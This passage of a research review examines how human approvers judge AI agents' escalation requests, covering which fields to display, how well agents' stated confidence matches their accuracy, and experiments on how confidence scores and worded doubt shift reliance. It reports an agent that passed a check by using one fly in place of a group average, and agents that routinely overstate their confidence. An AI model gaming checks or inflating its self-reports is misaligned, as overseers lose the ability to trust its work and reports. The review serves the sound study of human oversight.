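| Policy | What the approver sees at first | What happens to the agent's score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show none of the fields | The proposed deletion | The approver never sees them |
| Show only independent fields | The deletion, the model's name from the runtime, and the last read according to the database's own log | They appear only if something else has checked them |
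| Show fields on request | The deletion and a link to the details | The runtime records them, and the approver can open them |

Withholding all of the fields removes more of the agent's advocacy than withholding some, and an approver who wants evidence then has to look for it. None of the critics discussed here proposes this. Mitchell and colleagues want approvers to have better tools, and Atlassian wants reviewers to see what an agent did and why so that they don't have to reconstruct it.

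The best objection to withholding the fields is that an approver without the time or access to investigate would have to guess. Suppose such an approver can't tell sound requests from faulty ones, and again 80 of 100 are sound. If a wrong refusal does one unit of harm and a wrong approval does ten, approving everything does 200 units of harm and refusing everything does 80. It is then sensible to refuse every request, but that much underreliance makes the agent useless for those actions. An approver under pressure to keep work moving might instead approve them all. Withholding can also hide warnings from approvers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues showing that expressions of uncertainty in AI output reduce overreliance.

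Sometimes a fault is visible only in the agent's method. In the lab that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method.

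Restricting the request to independent fields addresses the complaint about authorship, much as CHEQ does by having the airline's server write the text. Of the policies here, this one follows most directly from the advocacy argument, and it would help most when a program can look up the deciding fact.

However, an independent check covers only what its designer thought to test, and approvers may overtrust the check instead of the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating test results as guarantees that code was correct. They also note that automated safety methods, including other AI systems used as judges, are limited by the scenarios their designers wrote into them.

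In another task from the fly lab, a sensible check could miss an error. A researcher plotted a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate, to check whether an agent had correctly labelled each leg as planted or swinging. But one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame, and the plot will still look right. A checker would also struggle to supply the agent's purpose, which approvers may need if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

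Showing the fields on request preserves the evidence for auditors without putting it in front of every approver. Passi and Singh recommend a similar interface for reviewing finished work, where people click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting users decide whether and when to see an AI system's output. An approver could look at the table first and then open the agent's explanation to see whether it missed anything.

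If the fields are a click away, approvers have to realise that they need to look. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often most needed a closer look when they felt confident, and a confident approver has little reason to click. The right level of detail is also hard to choose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in one tool call, while a person who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Keeping the fields a click away also changes who gets the blame. After a failed billing run, an investigator could establish that the approver had access to the agent's reasoning and never opened it, even if the queue had left no time to. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who absorb the responsibility for failures that others shaped.

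## Whether an AI system's stated confidence matches its accuracy

The case for showing a confidence score depends on the score at least ranking faulty actions below sound ones and, for some uses, on the number itself being accurate. Recent measurements show that agents' scores are usually much too high. How well the scores rank actions varies with the task and with how much of the work the agent has finished.

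### Ways to obtain a score

The easiest method is to ask the model, which is where the confidence level in Sato's format comes from. Asking adds only a few words of output, needs no access to the model's internals, and can cover a task of any length. But the number is also text generated by the model, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt instead of the model's uncertainty. The question also has to specify what the number measures. In the table case, an agent could be 93% sure that the deletion will run without an error, and be right, while the approver reads 93% as the chance that deleting the table is a good idea.

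A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Software can combine these probabilities into a confidence score with almost no extra computation, but providers of commercial models often keep them private. The scores also mostly measure certainty about wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but split the probability among them, so the score for each can be too low. For actions, the score can be too high, because the text of a deletion command may be highly predictable even if something still uses the table.

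Another approach is to run the model several times and see how often it reaches the same answer. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran each task eight times, which takes about eight times as much computation and yields a score only once the runs are finished. In most of its comparisons, agreement among the runs predicted failure less well than a single stated confidence did. An agent can't delete the same table eight times, so it would have to work in a copy of the database, and somebody would have to define when two sequences of commands count as the same action.

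Developers can train a separate predictor on past runs whose outcomes they know. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes one that reads the model's internal numerical states at each action, averages them over the run and estimates the chance of success. This works for runs with many steps, but it needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The predictor in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) estimates how likely each claim behind an action is to be wrong, using features such as the claim's age and source. It treats the model's stated confidence as one of these features, not as a probability. In the table case, it might well rate the claim about 90 days as reliable, since the claim is true, and the billing job would still go unnoticed.

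Confidence scores for single steps don't easily combine into a score for the whole action. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of success would all succeed about 60% of the time, but an agent's steps aren't independent, because early errors affect later steps. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A score of 50% is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the scores gives 25%, but both steps succeed half of the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but they never both succeed. An approver therefore needs an estimate for the whole action.

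### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that turned out right. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share right in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

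Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the score for prediction i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true estimate.

A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an approver distinguish sound actions from unsound ones. Suppose two systems each propose 100 actions, of which 80 are sound. One reports 80% confidence in every action, so its scores match its accuracy but give the approver no reason to check one action more closely than another. The other reports 95% for some actions and 20% for the rest. If those scores are also calibrated, the approver can see which actions are more likely to be unsound.

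| | Always reports 80% | Reports 95% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions at each score | 100 at 80% | 80 at 95%, 20 at 20% |
| Sound actions at each score | 80 | 76 and 4 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.875 |

The constant 80% gives the approver no reason to check one request before another. With the other system, 16 of the 20 faulty actions carry the low score. The last row shows this difference as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which, like d′, measures discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sound action has a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the score separates sound actions from faulty ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If impressions follow the normal curves assumed earlier, the approver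 with a d′ of 1.53 has an AUROC of about 0.86.

### Forecasts by models and agents

Early results on short questions were fairly encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompting. More recent models vary a lot. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 of them 200 questions with four options each, including some that nobody could answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among Google's newest.

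Agents forecasting their own success on long tasks do much worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. An agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model read the patch and the surrounding code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. As in an escalation request, the work was ready but nobody had accepted it yet. Li and colleagues had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and collected a confidence score at every step. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then attempt them. They excluded 13 that turned out to be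 already solved or badly formulated.

| Study | Forecaster | Mean stated confidence | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, finished patch | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, finished patch | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, finished patch | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, halfway through | 77% | 31% | 0.60 |
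| Li and colleagues | Five models, at completion | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, before attempting | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

Stated confidence exceeded actual success by at least 34 percentage points in every row. That is a good reason not to take a reported 93% on a deletion literally without outcome data for that agent and that kind of action. It doesn't imply that the true figure is 40% or 50%, because these were hard tasks that the agents mostly failed. An agent that does routine database work and is usually right has less room to be overconfident.

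The ranking results are more mixed. On the finished patches, the scores barely distinguished correct from incorrect work, and the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 included 0.5. The mathematical forecasts were more useful. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. The estimate of 0.71 is imprecise because the model resolved only nine conjectures, several of which were linked.

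For the research questions, the score became informative only when the agent had finished. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents switching between lines of search, so that a score given halfway often describes one the agent later drops. Three ways of asking for the score produced the same pattern. On command-line tasks, where commands change the system and agents change course less often, halfway scores were more informative, with AUROCs between about 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Deleting a table is more like those tasks, but the scores were for the whole task, whereas an approver has to judge one action within it.

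Agents don't reliably correct their forecasts as they work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to forecast their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many jobs. Some, including GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, became much more selective after seeing their own failures. Overconfidence would presumably also lead an agent that decides when to consult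 a person to ask too rarely.

False information can also raise a model's stated confidence. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison of a model's answers with and without an incorrect claim from another agent. The claim raised mean stated confidence from 45.5 to 69.2, while accuracy went from 32.5% to 34.0%. Similarly, if an old ticket wrongly described the database table as obsolete, an agent that read it might become more confident that the table should be deleted.

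### Training and recalibration

Most deployed models have been trained to produce outputs people prefer, and older evidence suggests that this harms calibration. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath's 2022 study found that such training can make models more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024) as finding that this training distorts models' internal probabilities. Neither result shows how much current training methods affect an agent's forecasts.

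Training for correct results alone doesn't seem to make a model's stated confidence reliable. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text simulation. At each step, the model reported the chance that its attempt would succeed. When the training rewarded only success and a correctly formatted score, AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.019, which could be due to chance. Adding a reward for scores close to the eventual outcome raised AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101, depending on the variant. It also reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success.

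The improvement was mainly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to what an approver needs, remained harder. Some of the apparent skill in such studies also comes from simpler signals. In Hathidara's tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output beat the trained score in two of three simulated environments. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Training made token probabilities less useful, because they became highest on steps that led to failure.

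A developer can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model by using past scores and outcomes to fit a curve that converts each score into an observed rate of correct predictions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) did this for a neural network that forecasts rain. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people can learn a similar correction if they see the outcome of every case. Approvers rarely get such complete feedback.

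A conversion that keeps scores in the same order can't improve AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues found that recalibration cut the error of GPT-5.2-Codex's patch reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 but left the AUROC at 0.58. The recalibrated reviewer would presumably report something near 35% for most patches, which is well calibrated but gives a person little help in choosing which ones to inspect.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs sometimes made its scores more informative. In one example, a patch that failed had added a new identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The standard reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this instruction lowered scores by about the same amount for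 correct and incorrect patches. With Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered scores more for incorrect patches, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks this increase could be due to chance. The bug-focused review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

### When policy selects the requests

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead approvers, because they see only some of the agent's actions. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 actions, and 900 of them are correct. Company policy requires a person to approve every payment. If the actions include 100 payments and 60 of those are correct, the approver sees a score of 90% on payments that are correct 60% of the time.

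| | Actions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments sent to the approver | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Other actions | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| All actions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An agent's confidence scores can be calibrated across all its actions but too high for the ones sent to a human approver. Suppose an agent gives every action a score of 90%, and only payments, which make up a tenth of its actions, need approval. If 60% of the payments and 93.3% of the other actions are right, overall accuracy is 90% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3%) and the calibration error is zero. Yet the actions in the approver's queue are right only 60% of the time. The scores are calibrated in the queue only if payments are as likely to be right as other actions with the same score.

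A gap between stated confidence and accuracy can change whether a request is worth checking. If a wrong payment costs $100 and a check costs $20, an approver who believes the system's stated confidence of 90% expects to lose $10 by approving without a check, and skips it. At the system's actual accuracy of 60%, the expected loss is $40, so the check is worthwhile.

Selection could also help the approver if most payments were simple recurring ones that the agent handled unusually well. But organisations tend to escalate large, unusual or irreversible actions, and an agent may well be less reliable on the unusual ones. None of the studies above measured calibration separately for the actions a policy would send to a person, but they do show that calibration differs between kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and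 slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer from memory.

If an agent's ratings contain random errors and it requests approval for the plan it rates highest, it will also tend to overrate that plan, even if its ratings of all the plans are right on average. This is because plans whose ratings are too high are more likely to be chosen. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was subject to a similar effect because it attempted only conjectures that it had rated at 50% or more. Some of the gap between 62% and 10% could come from that selection, but Khaitan and colleagues did not collect scores below 50%, so it's impossible to say how much.

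Operators can fix this by measuring outcomes separately for each kind of escalated action and telling the approver, for example, that 60% of payments with this score were right. The standard error of that figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 payments and about 11 with 20. The operator also has to find out whether refused payments would have been right, because they have no outcome to observe. Suppose the approver correctly refuses 25 of the 40 wrong payments and mistakenly refuses 5 of the 60 right ones. Of the 70 payments that go ahead, 55 are right, so an operator who counted only those would estimate the agent's accuracy at 79% instead of 60%.

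### When low confidence triggers the request

Many systems also escalate an action because its score is low. If the score is calibrated and nothing else determines what is escalated, each score keeps its meaning, but approvers see a narrower range of scores. Suppose an agent reports 95% for 900 actions, of which 855 are right, and 60% for 100 actions, of which 60 are right. The runtime escalates everything below 80%. The approver receives 40 of the 85 faulty actions, and the other 45 go ahead without review. Over all 1,000 actions, the score has an AUROC of about 0.70. In the queue, every request shows 60%, so the score can't help the approver distinguish correct actions from faulty ones. A real queue would contain a range of low scores, which would still help somewhat.

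Overconfidence leaves many more failures among the attempts that no one reviews. In the research tasks studied by Li and colleagues, 62% of attempts failed on average. Flagging finished attempts with confidence scores below 80% caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged attempts were failures. At these average rates, a person would review about 300 of every 1,000 attempts. The other 700 or so would go ahead, and about 48% of them would be wrong. Raising the cutoff to 90% would send about 535 attempts to a person, and 32% of the rest would still be wrong.

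Most organisations would combine both kinds of trigger, which makes scores hard to compare within a single queue. The approver might receive the 100 payments at 90%, sent by policy, and 100 other actions at 60%, sent because of their low scores. If 60 of each group are right, a payment marked 90% is as likely to be faulty as another action marked 60%. An approver short of time who started with the lowest scores would check all 100 other actions before any payments, and would find no more faults in those 100 checks than by choosing at random.

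## How confidence scores change human decisions

In experiments, people generally rely on an AI system more when its confidence score is high, and they seldom notice on their own when its scores are systematically too high or too low. Scores seem to improve people's decisions mainly when they can find better evidence after a score makes them doubtful.

### How far a score should move belief

Suppose that 80 of 100 requests are sound, and that the agent attaches the label "high confidence" to 90% of the sound requests and 70% of the faulty ones. The label then appears on 72 sound requests and 14 faulty ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, yields

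P(sound | label) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.86 ≈ 0.84

The label should therefore raise the approver's belief that a request is sound from 80% to only 84%. The label is weak evidence because it appears on faulty requests almost as often as on sound ones. To justify a belief of 95%, it would have to appear on no more than about 19% of the faulty requests.

A missing label is more informative than a present one, so an approver should react much more strongly to it. Only 8 sound and 6 faulty requests lack the label, so a request without it has a 57% chance of being sound.

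If a check costs $20, an approver who believes that 84% of requests labelled "high confidence" are sound should check one whenever a mistake would cost more than about $120. An approver who takes the label to mean 95% would check only when a mistake would cost more than $400, and would wrongly skip checks when the cost falls between those amounts.

### Selective trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each case, they made a prediction, saw some information about the AI, chose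 between their own prediction and the AI's, and then learned which had been right.

Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times in ten that the model is right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. People understood the scores and used them selectively. Those who saw them chose the AI's prediction more often than other participants when its confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was between 60% and 80%. Without scores, reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

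Yet their final predictions were not significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't help because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the AI was confident, the participant usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When it was unsure, the participant's own guess was no better. Some participants knew the individual's marital status, which their version of the model did not use, but this extra information made no significant difference.

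Participants in this experiment could choose only between two guesses. But in the table case, an approver who doubts the agent can open the query log and find the billing job. If a low score prompted the approver to check the log, the decision would be better than one based on the agent's judgement or the approver's hunch. The result therefore applies best to approvers who lack the time or access to investigate.

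A second experiment replaced the scores with explanations. For each prediction, a chart showed how much each of the eight facts had pushed the model towards an income above or below $50,000. These amounts were calculated by the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers had hoped that a chart with no dominant fact would warn people that the prediction was uncertain. Participants who saw the charts did not rely on the AI more selectively, and their accuracy did not improve. But the experiment compared only nine participants with groups of nine from the first experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The charts are also quite different from an agent's written reasons.

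### Whether people notice miscalibrated scores

The census model's scores were accurate, but agents' scores are usually too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice such errors. Participants judged whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right city for 70% of the photos. Its scores averaged 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for a third (overconfident).

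In the first experiment, 126 participants judged ten photos, answered questions about the AI, and then judged another 30 photos, without learning which answers were right. Only 29% of the group with the underconfident AI correctly described its scores as too low, and only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI correctly described its scores as too high. Random guessing among the three options would have produced 33%. Most participants thought the scores were appropriate.

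A second experiment, with 126 new participants, added two things during the first ten photos: a statement explaining whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and feedback after each photo on whether the participant had been right. The next 30 photos again came without feedback. The table gives results for those 30 photos in both experiments.

| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
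|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **Explanation and feedback** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 32% | 29% | 32% |
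| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without help, the overconfident AI led participants to adopt more of its wrong answers but no more of its right ones. They probably agreed with most of the right ones already, which may have left less room to adopt more. The underconfident AI mainly led participants to pass up right answers. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group that saw calibrated scores, although its suggestions were equally accurate. Ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a questionnaire on trust would not have revealed the problem.

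With help, about three quarters of participants recognised that the scores were too low or too high. Those with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy was not significantly better. They rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, even though the predictions were just as accurate. They seem to have discounted the AI as a whole, not only its scores, which amounts to approving less readily without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

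A stricter threshold for approvals could still be worthwhile. Over 30 photos, participants who had help with the overconfident AI made about 0.9 fewer switches to wrong answers and 1.5 fewer switches to right ones than those without help. If a switch to a wrong answer is treated as a faulty approval, and a missed switch to a right answer as the refusal of a sound request, the help would be worthwhile whenever a faulty approval did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from comparing two experiments with separate recruitment. Li and colleagues also combined the explanation with feedback, so their results don't measure the effect of a warning beside the score on its own.

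### Learning to correct the scores

People can learn to correct bad scores if they see enough outcomes. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people each watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, they saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. Every animation had equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning how the scores related to the outcomes.

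The AI was right half the time in every group. One group saw standard scores, which were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Other groups saw scores that were too high or too low, and a fourth group saw reversed scores, so the AI was more often right when its score was low.

| Scores | Judgements correct, first 10 attempts | Judgements correct, last 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
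| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants judged overconfident and underconfident scores as well as they judged standard ones. The group shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when it was also accepting 92% of the right ones. These participants had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as stricter.

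Participants had much more trouble with reversed scores. In that group, 44% were still right in 60% or less of their last 20 attempts, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A statistical model of their choices suggests that these participants had learned to ignore the scores but not to reverse them. A queue that combines several triggers could produce a similar reversal if its high-scoring payments were more often faulty than its low-scoring actions.

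The conditions for learning were unusually good. Someone who knew the right cutoff could have judged 97% of the AI's answers correctly, whereas agents' scores often barely separate good work from bad. The error in the scores was also constant, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. An approver who learned to subtract 20 points from every score would therefore underestimate the AI's accuracy on the easiest actions. A model's general ability isn't a reliable guide to how much to adjust its scores either, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the most accurate model they tested was not the best calibrated.

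Participants also saw about 25 mistakes in 50 attempts, far more than an approver would see in ordinary work, where some mistakes may never be discovered.

### Adjusting the displayed score

An operator could adjust the scores before approvers see them. Besides calibrating a model's predictions, Nizri and colleagues tried a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

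w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ determines how much people distort a stated probability. With a value of 0.71, which the researchers took from a survey estimate for US respondents, people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. For example, they treat a stated 90% as about 79%. The correction reverses this distortion, so the system has to display more than 90% for people to treat a calibrated 80% as 80%.

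In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone handled 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw the original predictions, calibrated ones, or versions with the prospect-theory correction.

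Calibration alone barely affected how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. The correlation rose slightly in the rain experiment and fell slightly in the loan experiment. Applying the prospect-theory correction to the calibrated predictions raised the correlation significantly in both experiments. Participants' trust ratings were much the same for all these versions of the predictions.

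Calibrating agents' scores could still be useful, even though calibrating the rain model's scores had only a weak effect. The rain model was much less miscalibrated to begin with than the coding agents described earlier, so its original scores had less potential to mislead.

A closer match between predictions and decisions means that people followed the system more, not that they decided better. Following the system more is useful only if the system is right. When an agent is overconfident, people's tendency to discount high probabilities protects the approver a little. If the theory holds, people would treat GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence of 73% in its patches as about 62%, which is still far above the 35% that were correct. The prospect-theory correction would remove this discount. It would also mislead an approver who uses the displayed number to calculate whether a check is worth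 doing.

### Confidence expressed in words

Even without a score, an approver may infer how confident an agent is from the way it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Their 301 participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw the models' ordinary explanations, but none saw the models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

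That hidden confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

Other participants saw responses that varied in length and wording. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. The longest added an explanation and had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People had more confidence in the longer responses but were no better at telling which were right, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the longest responses and 0.57 for the shortest. A longer explanation could likewise make an approver more likely to approve a request without making the decision more accurate.

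Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, to estimate what would happen if it always did. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer, their choices were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to improve on the AI's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments as a whole, participants who overruled the AI were right 33% of the time, while its answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

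An agent's stated confidence may be less useful than these hidden probabilities. For the finished patches described earlier, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect work no better than people in this study did by reading the explanations.

The choice of phrase can have a large effect on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Even "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular degree of confidence, led to reliance 68% of the time. The paper's listed percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between doubt and certainty is too large to be chance.

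In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied expressions of doubt by giving 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions, which they could answer using any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

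| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("it's not clear") had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so this is only weak evidence that an agent should use the first-person wording.

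The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so a doubtful answer was as likely to be right as any other, and the doubt gave participants no reason to trust it less. Expressing doubt seems to have helped by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

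Since half of the AI's answers were right, the averages in the table also give a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They accepted about 67% of the wrong answers when the AI expressed no doubt, and about 52% when it expressed doubt in the first person. In both groups, they accepted about 95% or more of the right answers. Expressing doubt thus reduced overreliance without causing much underreliance, as a designer of escalation requests would want.

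Expressing doubt at random could help only because the AI was so unreliable, and participants with no AI were the most accurate. If 95% of an agent's requests are sound, random doubt would mostly prompt unnecessary checks. Doubtful wording is then worth the approver's time only if it appears more often on faulty requests than on sound ones.

### From advice to approvals

In the census and multiple-choice experiments, information about the AI's confidence helped people decide when to doubt it, but they had no better answer to fall back on. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could look for a better answer, and expressions of doubt made them more accurate even though the doubt carried no information. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many other ways, but it supports pairing a low score with a direct link to the relevant evidence, such as the database's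 query log.

| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | What else participants could use |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 25% | Facts about each individual |
| Li and colleagues, city photos | 30% | The photo |
| Li and Steyvers | 50% | Nothing useful |
| Nizri and colleagues, rain | About 20% | Nothing about the day |
| Nizri and colleagues, loans | About 20% | Details of the loan and borrower |
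| Steyvers and colleagues | 37% to 50% | Their own knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | Any source, including the internet |

In the census, dot, rain and loan experiments, participants learned within moments whether the AI had been right. Approvers get slower and less complete feedback, so they are more like the people who judged city photos without feedback and did not notice that the scores were wrong.

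The stakes were also very low, as the census participants gained 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. An approver who could cause a $10,000 failure might check the request whatever its score, in which case showing the score would make little difference. But high stakes could also make an approver rely on the score more, because a reported confidence of 93% would provide an excuse if the action went wrong.

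Participants who judged photos, census records or loans could form an opinion from the material, and they recorded it before seeing the AI's answer. An approver usually sees the proposed action before forming an opinion, and may not be able to judge it from the request alone. A high score could therefore replace the approver's own judgement more easily than in those experiments.

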